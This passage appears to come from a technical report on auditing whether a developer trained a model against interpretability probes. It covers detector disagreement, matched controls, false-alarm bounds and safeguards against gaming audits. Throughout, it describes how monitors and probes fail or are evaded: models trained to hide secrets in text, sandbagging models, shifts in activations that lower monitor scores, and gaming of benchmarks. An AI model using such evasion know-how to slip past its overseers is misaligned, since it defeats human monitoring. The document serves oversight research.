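An auditor who has D3 can make one of the measurements more specific. Let δ be the average difference between Model A's activations and the earlier checkpoint's on the same texts. D3 applies a sigmoid to w·h + b, so w·δ is exactly the change in its average pre-sigmoid score. The auditor can compare w·δ with the same quantity for the matched controls, and with the change along many random directions of the same length as w. If Model A has moved much further than the controls in the direction opposite to w, but no further than they have along the random directions, the change is at least specific to what D3 measures.

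That could still have an innocent explanation. D3 detects signs of sabotage, and training based on a model's behaviour to stop it from sabotaging could move its activations in the same direction. The controls only account for this if they had the same behavioural training. If the developer has kept a probe secret, the auditor has no w to use.

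## Comparing independent detectors and narrowing the test prompts

When a developer trains a model against one probe, other detectors of the same behaviour may keep working. If D3 was a training target and a second sabotage detector was not, the two may start to give different results on texts where their results used to match. The auditor can count these mismatches without knowing which detector is correct.

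There is some evidence that other detectors can still work after a model is trained against a probe. When the fixed probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* stopped firing, a language model that graded the replies still rated their average harmfulness above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) reports that fresh probes and an unrelated signal based on the model's attention still detected a model trained against a probe.

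The comparison will miss some violations, though. When the researchers kept updating their harmfulness probes, the replies themselves became less harmful. A probe and a text grader would then both show an improvement, so the auditor would find no disagreement between them even though the training had used a probe.

### Measuring an excess of disagreement

1. Choose detectors that differ in the layers they read, their architecture, their fitting data and their kind. Besides D3, which is linear, the auditor might use a nonlinear probe, a probe on sparse autoencoder features, and a behavioural test, such as a language model that reads the agent's actions. (A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a long learned list.)
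2. Fit all the probes to the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, then run them unchanged on the matched controls and Model A, using the same texts.
3. Set each probe's threshold separately for each model, so that it flags 1% of innocent texts.
4. For each pair of detectors, count how often they give the same verdict on sabotage texts. The controls show how much disagreement is normal.

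The second step matters because an old probe and a refitted one can give different results even when the model has not been trained against probes. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a game in which a model's instructions give it a secret bit (0 or 1) to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The study tested one Llama model on many versions of these instructions without changing its weights. On one version, a probe refitted to that version and a probe fitted to another version both classified the ally trials perfectly. On the rival trials, the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other probe had an AUROC of 0.986.

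A base model can't replace the controls here. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found that probes fitted to distinguish a deliberately underperforming model from its base model also flagged 99% of the examples from harmless fine-tuned models.

Among the 2,000 probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the best one depended on the type of deception, so two good probes fitted for different types should often disagree.

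In this invented example, each percentage is the share of 1,000 sabotage texts on which two detectors give the same verdict.

| Pair of detectors | Ten matched controls | Model A |
|---|---|---|
| D3 and the nonlinear probe | 84–88% | 70% |
| D3 and the text monitor | 78–83% | 66% |
| The nonlinear probe and the text monitor | 79–84% | 81% |

Agreement has fallen only in the pairs that include D3, so D3 is the detector to investigate. The text monitor is a useful reference point because its verdicts can't have changed. It reads only the text, which is the same for every model.

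It also helps to check which probe flags the texts they disagree on. Suppose that on a typical control, D3 alone flags 60 texts and the nonlinear probe alone flags 80, while on Model A the numbers are 30 and 270. If both probes had just become noisier, both numbers would probably have risen, but D3's fell.

The auditor should also allow for agreement by chance. If D3 flags 46% of the texts on Model A and the nonlinear probe flags 70%, two unrelated detectors with those rates would agree on 0.46 × 0.70 + 0.54 × 0.30, or about 48% of the texts. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, is

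kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Corrected for chance, the probes' agreement on Model A is (0.70 − 0.48)/(1 − 0.48), or about 0.42. On the typical control, where the two probes flag 70% and 72% and agree on 86%, it is 0.66. So the probes still disagree more on Model A after the correction. But by chance alone, Model A would be the most extreme of the eleven models one time in eleven.

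Real differences may be much smaller. In Wehner and Fritz's toxicity study, a penalty on one probe lowered that probe's AUROC by only 0.022 relative to the held-out probes, and a penalty from ten probes in turn made almost no difference.

### What makes detectors independent

Detectors with different designs may share weaknesses. Hollinsworth and colleagues built four types of probe, but all four read the same six layers and were trained on the same transcripts. If those transcripts lack some kind of deception, all four may miss it.

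The game with allies and rivals shows how bad a shared blind spot can be. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe fitted only to those trials can't learn to tell them apart. The researchers tested such probes on a model they had rewarded for lying to rivals. On the rival trials, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.006 at the final layer, which is almost perfectly backwards. Probes fitted to both kinds of trial scored 1.000. An auditor who fitted ten different architectures only to ally trials might have found that they all agreed, even though they were all wrong on rival trials.

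*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) raises the possibility of another blind spot shared by all deception probes. They may miss a misaligned model that sincerely holds its harmful views, because it isn't lying when it states them.

A behavioural test is not necessarily independent of a probe. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) examines detectors that compute a harm score from a model's internals. It tests whether a score merely reflects the model's decision to refuse by using prompts that one model refuses and another answers. It concludes that, at the same false alarm rate, such monitors work no better than the model's own behaviour. If two detectors both depend on the decision to refuse, their agreement provides little more evidence than one result alone.

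The auditor can quickly compare the directions of linear probes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) does this for five probes of the same behaviour, which differ in how they find a direction and how they combine tokens. If the cosine similarity between two directions is close to 1, the probes are effectively the same detector. A low similarity does not prove that they are different detectors. For example, suppose two entries of the activation vector are always equal, and one probe reads only the first while the other reads only the second. The probes' directions have a similarity of 0, but their scores are identical.

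It is better to measure how often detectors make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) proposes a chance-adjusted measure of this for language models, and an auditor could apply the same idea to detectors. The overlap can be large. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) tested two classifiers on 82,332 cases, and each was wrong in 19 or 20% of them. Both were wrong in 13.4% of cases, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. The system that combined them made 57% of its errors on cases where the two classifiers agreed.

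Adding a poor detector for the sake of variety doesn't help. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) found that skilled monitors tend to agree, while weak ones disagree largely because they make different mistakes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) offers a way to check whether a new kind of probe is worth adding. Researchers pick the best available method on one set of data, once with the new probe among the candidates and once without it, then compare the two choices on fresh data. If the new probe doesn't improve detection, its disagreements with D3 may be mostly noise.

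Agreement among detectors is also weak evidence of innocence if the developer trained against all of them, or if training against one weakened the others. The detectors would then all miss the same sabotage, which is one reason to withhold some detectors from the developer.

### Models that hide a secret in their text

Research on data leaks directly tests the use of several detectors. Suppose a bank runs an open model on its own computers, and someone has fine-tuned the model to encode confidential details from its prompts in the wording of harmless-looking replies, where an outsider who knows the code could read them. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (January 2026), Westphal, Navaie and Rosas argue that statistics of the text won't reveal this, because ordinary fine-tuning changes them just as much. They looked for the secret in the activations instead. In most cases, probes at the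 final layer read individual bits of the secret with 95 to 100% accuracy in the tampered models, compared with about 60% in the base models.

In *Now You (Still) See Me* (June 2026), Westphal, Douglas and colleagues extended the test to five open models with 8 or 14 billion weights. They put a random four-character secret in each prompt and recorded the activations while the model wrote a 32-token reply. They then fitted two kinds of probe, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict a vector that represents the secret. The score was the average cosine similarity, ignoring its sign, between the predicted and true vectors on replies not used for fitting.

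The researchers ran the same procedure on each unmodified base model and set a detection threshold at each layer that 5% of the base model's scores exceeded. They flagged a model only if its score passed the threshold at every layer they tracked, so the false alarm rate for the base model is below 5% unless the layers always cross their thresholds together. Counting a model as detected when either probe flags it raises the limit on that rate to 10%. But the researchers calibrated on base models only, so the false alarm rate is unknown for fine-tuned models that were not trained against interpretability tools. It could be high, since Soopal and colleagues found a rate of 99% in a different test that also compared models with a base model.

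The linear probe detected four of the five models, missing Qwen3-14B. The nonlinear probe missed only Llama-3.1-8B, so together they detected all five. After the models were trained further against linear probes, neither kind of probe detected any of them.

Given that result, an auditor who looked for excess disagreement between the two kinds of probe would have flagged the wrong versions of the models. The probes disagreed about two of the five models before the further training and about none afterwards, because by then both were wrong about all five. Larger nonlinear probes mostly didn't help, although a very wide one did detect Phi-4-14B.

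The researchers then narrowed the test prompts. They wrote 2,000 prompts of the form "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?", changing only the bracketed words and the secret, and replaced the original, varied prompts with these in steps. As the share of template prompts rose, the probes recovered more of the secret from the five models, and both kinds of probe detected all five again. The secret was still present for the probes to find, since the models transmitted it in full in 52 to 77% of replies.

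The researchers also ran the base models on the same prompts, which proved essential. When they then fixed the entire prompt except the secret, even the base models' activations revealed a lot about it. The secret is part of the prompt, so it always affects the activations a little, and this effect is easy to see when nothing else varies. An auditor who narrows the prompts must therefore rerun the reference model and the controls on the narrowed set.

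### Why fixing the wording could help

A one-bit example illustrates the researchers' explanation. The secret is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The user's wording supplies a second random bit, say 0 for "Can you" and 1 for "Could you". Part of the model's activations stores 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they match.

| Secret | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
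| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A result of 1 is equally likely to come from either secret, so a probe that reads only the result can do no better than chance, and neither can one that reads only the wording. The result and the wording together determine the secret, but no linear probe can combine them correctly. If every prompt begins with "Can you", the result equals the secret, so a linear probe can read it.

Narrowing the test prompts partway helps somewhat. If 90% of them begin with "Can you", the result matches the secret 90% of the time. It then provides about 0.53 bits of information about the secret, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

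Westphal and colleagues prove two theorems that generalise this. For both, they divide the activations into a content part and a wording part, which depends only on how the user phrased the prompt. They assume that the secret is independent of the phrasing, that the content part determines what the reply is about, and that the two parts together determine the reply. They also assume that someone who knows the code can recover the secret from the reply with only a small loss.

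- The first theorem adds the assumption that the content part looks exactly like the base model's, whatever the secret. Then the secret, apart from the small loss, can be found only in the combination of the content part and the wording part.
- The second theorem covers prompts that leave little uncertainty about the wording part. If that uncertainty plus the loss is smaller than the uncertainty about the secret, the content part must contain some information about the secret. It then can't look exactly like the base model's.

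There are 95⁴ (about 81 million) possible secrets, or 26.3 bits. Suppose the subject of the reply reveals nothing about the secret and transmission loses 1 bit. Then the combination contains at least 25.3 bits, by the first theorem. If a template leaves 10 bits of uncertainty about the wording, the content part contains at least 26.3 − 1 − 10 = 15.3 bits, by the second theorem.

The second theorem guarantees only that information remains, and a particular probe may still be unable to read it. The first doesn't guarantee that probes will fail, because real probes read all of the activations, including the wording part. The researchers acknowledge that a strong enough detector could recover the secret this way. They didn't measure how many bits of uncertainty their template left. The detection results fit the theory, but they may have a simpler explanation. Less varied prompts produce less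 varied activations, which makes a faint signal easier for a probe to learn.

### How far this carries over to deception

In these experiments, the researchers chose each secret at random and knew what the probe should find. An auditor looking for deception must first establish what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence for this: the belief follows from a fact stated in the text, such as a tool's output; the model gives a different answer once the pressure to lie is gone; or the model's training required it to learn the fact. Only the first kind lets the auditor label a text without knowing anything about the model.

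The theorems also apply only if the secret varies from prompt to prompt. A hidden goal usually stays the same, so for a single model there is no uncertainty to measure, and the theorems guarantee nothing. They assume that someone with the code can recover the secret from the reply, but a model that always denies its goal may give the same reply as a model without one. If a careful reader can recognise the deception from the content of the text, the guaranteed amount of hidden information is again zero.

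The auditor can get closer to the original experiment by planting a known fact. For example, the auditor could have a tool return a random number and instruct the model to misreport it. The game in *The Truth Was Never Gone* has this form, and its labels have the same structure as the one-bit example. The true bit equals the required answer for an ally and the opposite of the required answer for a rival. A linear probe that could read only the role and the required answer would therefore fail on a mixture of allies and rivals, but work on either group alone. The same pattern could appear in a model that nobody had trained against a probe, so better detection on narrowed prompts doesn't prove such training. In the game, however, linear probes fitted to both groups worked, but they may have been reading a copy of the bit from the prompt.

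*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses questions with known answers in a similar way. It compares the answer that a model's activations indicate is correct with the answer the model gives, and treats a mismatch as a warning sign. The method is valid only for models that haven't been trained to evade it. It also can't distinguish knowledge that training erased from knowledge the model never had.

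Narrowing the prompts can also make detection harder. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested probes that detect malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads. On applications included in the fitting data, the probes' median AUROC was 0.99 in the usual test and 0.87 when each attack was compared with a closely matched harmless example. The probes apparently scored higher in the usual test because they could also rely on other features of the conversation.

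The auditor could write sabotage and innocent versions of a single agent task from one template, vary only a few details, and refit the probes on Model A and the controls. In the earlier invented example, a refitted probe scored 0.83 on Model A and 0.94 on the control with varied texts. Suppose the template raised Model A's score by 0.10, to 0.93, and the control's by only 0.01, to 0.95. That would suggest that Model A's activations still contain the information and that varied wording makes it harder to read. The auditor would then have reason to question the developer, but the strength of this evidence would be unknown because nobody has measured how often ordinary training produces the same pattern.

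## Ruling out ordinary training as the cause

Suppose D3 has lost accuracy on Model A, its raw scores have fallen, and it now disagrees with the other detectors. The developer denies using a probe and blames reinforcement learning, quantization or a new chat format. Researchers have measured how most ordinary changes affect a probe, so the auditor can quickly reject some of these explanations. To judge the rest, the auditor needs to know how often honest training produces a result like Model A's, which requires a surprisingly large number of honestly trained models.

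### Quantization explains little, fine-tuning a lot

Developers often quantize a model before release, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model is cheaper to run. Duan measured the effect on fixed probes 840 times. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of cases and never ended up below 0.70. Fine-tuning caused a drop of that size about half the time and left about 14% of probes below 0.70. Quantization alone therefore probably doesn't explain a fall from 0.95 to 0.70. However, fine-tuning an already quantized model did more damage than anything else Duan tried.

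Safety training is a much better explanation. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that standard probes lost roughly 0.08 to 0.10 AUROC after Qwen2.5-3B had extra training to refuse harmful requests. Shire and Kim found that safety-oriented fine-tuning changed a probe's false alarm rate more than the same amount of general fine-tuning did. Such training usually reproduces the pattern in which D3 fails and a refitted probe works.

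Fine-tuning can also damage one probe and leave another intact. Across all of Duan's updates, probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Probes for harmful requests failed mainly after safety training and hardly changed after privacy training. An auditor who sees one detector fail while others keep working might therefore wrongly conclude that the developer targeted it, when the developer only trained the model on the same subject. Damage can peak at certain layers too. When Duan fine-tuned quantized models, probes on the middle layers were damaged most, so a peak at the layer D3 reads isn't necessarily caused by D3.

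Reinforcement learning on outputs is the hardest explanation to judge because its effects range from almost nothing to a complete reversal. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) examined some public checkpoints trained only by reinforcement learning, whose activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's for each prompt. Tsatsos excluded these checkpoints from the study because they had changed too little to test a probe. But the reinforcement learning runs described earlier clearly worsened the performance of old probes, and pushed some below chance. Published results therefore can't establish whether reinforcement learning caused a given change, so the auditor needs matched controls.

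### Updates that shift every score

Ordinary updates can also produce what looks like a fall in D3's raw scores. Shire and Kim measured changes in false alarm rate that varied widely between updates. In each row below, the threshold flagged about 1% of benign prompts before the update. The first two rows use a different set of prompts from the others.

| Ordinary update | False alarm rate multiplied by | Detection rate before | Detection rate after |
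|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat model | 17.4 | 40% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B base to Llama 3.1 8B base | 3.2 | 42% | 57% |
| Llama 3 8B chat to Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2.3 | 77% | 84% |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71% | 90% |
| OLMo 2 7B, final reinforcement learning stage | 1.06 | 83% | 84% |
| Tülu 3 8B, final reinforcement learning stage | 0.91 | 83% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 74% | 37% |

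An auditor could mistake the change in the last row for the effect of training against a probe. False alarms fell to about one eighteenth of their old rate and the detection rate halved, but AUROC only fell from 0.978 to 0.973. The fixed probe in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* failed in much the same way, but Mistral can't have trained against Shire and Kim's probes, because they didn't exist yet. The new version also changed two settings that govern how the model handles long texts, so the auditor should compare configuration files before attributing the change to the weights.

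*LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports that off-the-shelf models shift their activations slightly in the direction that lowers a monitor's score when instructed to. Such a shift therefore does not prove that a model was trained to evade monitors.

New chat formats may have caused some of the rises in false alarm rate. Nine of Shire and Kim's comparisons used each chat model's own format. The false alarm rate at least doubled in two of them, and in both the format had changed as well as the weights. OLMo 2 went from raw text to a chat template, and Llama 3.1 added a default system message. Qwen2.5 also changed its default system message, but its false alarm rate rose by only 3%. Shire and Kim did not separate the effect of the format from that of the weights. An auditor can separate them by giving both models exactly the same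 tokens, then repeating the test with each model's own format.

In 90% of 63 tests, changes in the average and spread of the scores on benign texts were enough to reproduce the change in the false alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5. The auditor should therefore record the average and spread of D3's scores on benign texts for every control. If the controls' averages all rise and Model A's falls, the developer can't attribute the difference to training that the controls also had.

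### Distillation, further pretraining and merging

Distillation trains one model on text that a stronger model wrote. Tsatsos fitted probes for harmful requests to four base models and applied them, unchanged, to a distilled version and an instruction-tuned chat version of each. Distillation rotated the direction between the average safe and unsafe prompts by 30 to 35 degrees, and instruction tuning by 17 to 34 degrees. The probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Both kinds of training therefore produce the same geometric signs as training against interpretability tools, but D3 would probably still work.

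An auditor who finds that the sabotage direction has rotated should check whether other directions rotated as much. Tsatsos built 38 comparison directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether the prompt begins with "How". Under distillation, most of them rotated about as much as the safety direction, and the direction for prompt length rotated more in every model family.

The probes also kept more of the separation between the two classes than the angles predict. If rotation were the only problem and the classes formed equal round clouds, a probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation, where θ is the angle. Angles of 30 to 35 degrees would leave 82 to 86%, but the probes kept 88 to 98% on the distilled models. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was at right angles to what the probe measures. A penalty on D3's score would act on exactly what D3 measures, so a loss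 of separation much larger than the angle predicts might be a useful warning sign. Nobody has tested this on models with known histories.

Further pretraining can look like a violation, as the tripled false alarms on the Llama 3.1 base model show. Like post-training, it can also hide a violation by making refitted probes more accurate. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, the error of refitted truth probes on OLMo-3 7B fell from 0.151 after the first stage of pretraining to 0.105 after the second.

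Merging adds together weight changes learned in separate training runs. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained a base model on invented documents and then added the resulting weight change to the finished chat model. They tested the merged model with probes that had been fitted to the original chat model to separate statements about real things from statements about fictional ones. The merge lowered the probes' AUROC from 0.84 to 0.75 on Qwen3-14B, but by only 0.01 on Llama-3.3-70B.

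### When the model has really lost the property

Ordinary training can weaken the information a probe detects. Nutter and colleagues also trained the chat models directly on the invented documents, which described fictitious companies and products as real. Qwen3-14B then became confused about things the documents didn't mention. For example, the probability it gave that Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, was real rose from 3% to 53%. The probes' AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 because the model's beliefs had changed, not because it was concealing them.

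An auditor can look for this by questioning the model. The gap between real and made-up things in Qwen3-14B's answers shrank from 87 percentage points to 31, and the gap in its probe scores from 30 to 10. But made-up things gained credibility in the answers, while the probe scores changed mainly because real things lost it. Small mismatches between a model's answers and its activations are therefore not evidence of concealment.

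The auditor could show Model A the labelled texts and ask which ones contain sabotage. If both the model and a refitted probe do badly, the model may have become worse at recognising sabotage. If the model answers almost perfectly but the refitted probe fails, the information is still there in a form the probe can't detect. The model might answer badly on purpose, so bad answers are weaker evidence than good ones.

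A model that has really lost the property may still have been trained against a probe, because such training can also remove the behaviour itself. Ordinary training explains the loss only if a control model with the same behavioural training has lost the property too.

### Why membership inference can't prove its case

Copyright disputes have produced a close parallel to the auditor's problem. Membership inference is a family of tests that guess whether a given text was in a model's training data, usually from how well the model predicts it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that no such test can convince a court unless the accuser knows its false alarm rate, which is

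Pr[the test flags f], where f is a model trained on everything except the text

The probability is over the randomness of training. Measuring it requires retraining the model many times without the text. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the data or the training procedure, and couldn't afford the runs.

Accusers have tried to get round this with substitutes, such as running the test on articles published after the developer collected its data. But newer articles cover newer events, so a model may find older ones easier to predict even if it never saw them. Comparing articles from just before and just after the cut-off date reduces this problem, but it works for very few texts, and the developer may have collected that source long before that date.

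A subtler substitute compares a published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne, and that a developer removes every excerpt of the books from a model's training data. The Harry Potter version would still be easier for the model to predict than the Leo Osborne version, because the web's many reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter remain in the training data.

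In the audit of Model A, f would be a matched control. Extra test texts, extra layers and unrelated public models are substitutes for it. The Harry Potter problem also applies here. If staff rewrote some training environments after D3 raised an alarm, a control trained on those environments would still be influenced by D3, even if D3 was never used in its reward.

A developer under suspicion can also challenge the test itself. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, showed that membership tests often flag texts or images that merely resemble the training data. They describe how the accused could discredit an auditor in court by demonstrating this. Similarly, the developer of Model A could train a few models heavily for honesty without using any probe. If the auditor's test flagged those models too, the developer could use them to discredit the test.

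### Replies and later work

Zhang and colleagues offer a way to know the false alarm rate without retraining a model. Suppose a publisher picks an identifier at random from 1,000 candidates and hides it in an article. Later, the publisher ranks all 1,000 by how well the model predicts them. If the model never trained on the chosen identifier, the publisher's choice had no effect on the model, so that identifier has at most a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten. The publisher knows this rate because it made the random choice itself. Watermarks, which mark a text with a random pattern of word choices, work on the same principle. Zhang and colleagues also accept word-for-word reproduction of a long passage as proof that the model trained on it.

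*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) uses random identifiers that already occur in training data, so nothing has to be planted, and generates new ones in the same format for comparison. With 100 suspect identifiers per test, the method detected every collection that had been part of the training data and produced no false positives. The new identifiers must match the original format exactly, since a generator that changed upper case to lower case made collections outside the training data appear to be part of it.

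Other work tries to limit errors statistically. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a wrapper for existing tests that limits the expected share of false claims among the records they flag. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) has a similar aim for sets of training texts. This helps when making thousands of claims about texts, but the auditor is making one claim about one model.

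*What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) found that membership inference tests remain unreliable even when a near-copy of the text counts as a match, because someone can tamper with the training data to mislead them. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) concludes that uncertain results can guide further investigation but leave room for plausible deniability.

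An auditor could apply the same random choice to probes, although this is untested. Before training begins, the auditor fits 200 sabotage probes to different random samples of texts, picks one at random to give the developer as D3, and keeps the other 199 private. After training, the auditor ranks all 200 by how much AUROC they have lost. If D3 had no influence on training, it has a 1% chance of being among the two probes that lost the most, and the auditor can calculate this without training any controls.

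The method might miss many cases. If training against D3 damaged all 200 probes equally, D3 wouldn't stand out. In Wehner and Fritz's toxicity study, the gap between penalised and held-out probes was small. The method also can't detect the use of a probe that the developer built for itself. And D3 could stand out because staff had responded to its alarms, which the promise may allow, since any influence breaks the independence.

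### When a matched control solves the problem

Zhang and colleagues' objection assumes an outsider. An auditor who has the developer's cooperation can train matched controls. The objection then falls away if the following conditions hold:

- The controls start from a checkpoint that no probe had influenced.
- Their data and environments don't reflect decisions that staff made because of a probe.
- The auditor can confirm that no probe took part in their training.
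- They are of the same size as Model A and have the same amount of training.

Small models trained by a similar recipe fail the last condition.

### How many controls the auditor needs

Cooperation doesn't make controls cheap. Suppose a test wrongly flags a share p of innocent models. The chance that it passes n independent controls is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that the auditor can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

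p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A test that flags none of 20 control models could still flag up to 14% of models that were never trained against interpretability tools, because the 95% upper confidence bound on its false positive rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139.

| Controls, none flagged | Highest false alarm rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

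A single false alarm makes things worse. To show a rate below 1% with one control flagged, the auditor needs 473 controls in total.

The 14% is consistent with an innocent model having a 1 in 21 chance (4.8%) of being more extreme than all of 20 controls. The 4.8% is an average over possible sets of controls. The auditor has only one set, and if its models happen to be unusually similar to one another, the true rate is higher.

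Nobody can assemble 299 matched controls from frontier models. Frontier models have no agreed count, but six companies have promised to hire outside auditors, and if each could offer ten models, the auditor would have 60. If all 60 passed, the false alarm rate would be below about 5%. But these models wouldn't be matched to Model A, and each company would first have to show that it hadn't trained them against a probe, which is what the test is meant to detect.

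An experiment with many measurements can also contain few models. Duan's study has 2,520 measurements but only 21 updated models, because each model was measured 120 times (four kinds of probe, six layers and five random samples). The 21 were built from two originals, and six of them are copies of others with the same fine-tuning stored differently. Hurtado's false alarm rate of 0.11 for detecting removed refusals was based on 37 benign models. Models that share a parent also tend to fail together, so even the number of models can overstate the evidence.

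An auditor can't convert the distance between a model's score and the controls' average into a false alarm rate. Suppose refitted probes on 20 controls average 0.935 with a standard deviation of 0.008. Model A's 0.83 is then 13 standard deviations below the average, which would practically never happen in an honest run if honest runs followed a bell curve. But 20 runs are too few to show whether they follow one that far from the average, and a bug or a bad batch of data can produce an outlier in an honest run. The distance is still a good reason to demand an explanation from the developer.

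### Building the control set

1. **List the ordinary changes.** The developer states everything that differs between the earlier checkpoint and Model A, including merges, quantization, settings and chat format. The auditor removes the differences that need no training to remove, for instance by testing both models at the same precision and on identical tokens.
2. **Choose the controls before testing any.** Most should repeat the disputed stage from different random seeds. Duan fine-tuned for safety with three seeds, and the median changes in AUROC differed by up to 0.024, so a single control could easily mislead. A few should have extra training for honesty or against sabotage, based on outputs alone.
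3. **Name one main test.** For Model A this might be the AUROC of a refitted probe at layer 20 on a fixed set of texts. Anything else the auditor measures can suggest questions for the developer but can't decide the result.
4. **Set the threshold on some controls and check it on others.** The auditor could use ten controls to choose a threshold of 0.90 and another 20 to count false alarms. Only the second group counts towards the table above.
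5. **Deposit the plan.** Shire and Kim logged 137 dated entries in their own repository, 107 of which stated a prediction, and published the failures along with the successes. An auditor should go further and give an outside party a hash of the whole plan before running the test on Model A.
6. **Keep every control.** If one of them fails, the auditor may investigate why, but it stays in the count unless the plan already gave a reason to exclude it.
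7. **Report the limit with the verdict.** If none of the 20 checking controls falls below 0.90 and Model A scores 0.83, the auditor reports that the test flagged Model A and that its false alarm rate could be as high as 14%. A likelihood ratio would also require the detection rate, which the auditor can only estimate from models known to have been trained against a probe.

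## Keeping forensic tests from becoming training targets

Suppose the auditor's test for Model A works, and regulators and customers start to rely on it. A refitted probe scores at least 0.90 on every honest control, so the auditor fails any model that scores lower. This gives the developer a reason to make its next model score at least 0.90, even if it trained that model against interpretability tools. A passing score is then ambiguous, just as a low score is on a probe that a developer has trained against.

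Hurtado produced a small model that passed the two-signal audit for removed refusals but gave unsafe answers to all 20 harmful test prompts. This doesn't seem to happen by accident, since in six ordinary fine-tunes the weight signal stayed high even as the models lost their refusals.

A developer can also weaken a test without meaning to. Suppose the auditor reports that Model A failed because a refitted probe lost accuracy at layer 20. The developer's staff, who know they never used a probe, look for the cause, change the mix of training data and retrain until the probe recovers. Each step is reasonable, and the promise may allow it, but after a few rounds the staff have fitted the model to the test.

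Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, measured how often this kind of selection goes wrong in programming for graphics chips. Three language models rewrote programs over 10 to 15 rounds, and an automatic loop kept each version that beat the previous best on a few fixed settings. Nobody told the models to game the benchmark. Of the 53 final programs that were at least 5% faster on those settings, 16 showed no such gain on a setting that Gallego had held back. One ran eight times as fast as the original on the measured settings but 10% slower on the held-back one. For two of the 16, the explanation was innocent because the hardware was already at its limit. The 30% failure rate doesn't carry over to audited models, but in this experiment selecting programs by their score was enough to make the score unreliable.

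### Safeguards in the order an auditor would use them

1. Before receiving Model A, the auditor writes a test plan and publishes its hash. The plan lists a pool of possible tests, the threshold for each, and a rule for drawing some of them at random. It should also contain a long random string, or the developer could hash every plausible plan and look for a match. This costs almost nothing, and it stops the auditor from changing the test after seeing the result. It doesn't stop the developer from preparing for every test in the pool.

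2. The auditor holds back some detectors, along with the texts used to fit them. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, show why public data won't do: a platform that knows which dataset a regulator will use can easily fool the regulator. The auditor has to build these detectors and run them on the matched controls without the developer's help, which is expensive. They may still share a blind spot with the detectors that the developer knows about.

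3. The auditor takes custody of the weights, and only then draws the tests. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) recalls that Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of polarization. With custody, every test runs on the same file. But storing a frontier model's weights securely is costly, and a leak would be a disaster for the developer. The auditor could instead record the file's hash and run the tests on the developer's premises. Either way, the auditor must also check that the file matches the model that customers use.

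4. The auditor limits submissions, counting retrained versions of the same model together. The main cost falls on an honest developer who fails through a false alarm and has few chances to try again. The limit also doesn't cover rehearsals, because a developer can run any published test on its own candidates as often as it likes. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) suggests registering the developer's plan for training and choosing models in advance, then using audits of code and data to confirm that the submitted model came from that plan.

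5. The auditor reports only pass or fail. Staff then can't tune the model to a particular layer or detector, but an honest developer can't find out what went wrong either.

6. People who know the hidden tests don't work on training, and training staff don't see the auditor's results beyond the verdict. This shrinks a pool of experts that is already small, since many of the people who can build good probes work for developers. It also weakens over time as people change jobs.

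7. After submission, the auditor designs at least one new test. A developer can't have trained against a test that didn't exist, although a new test may resemble an old one. The greater danger is that an auditor who can invent tests freely will keep going until one of them flags Model A. The auditor should therefore develop the new test on controls and publish a hash of it before running it on Model A.

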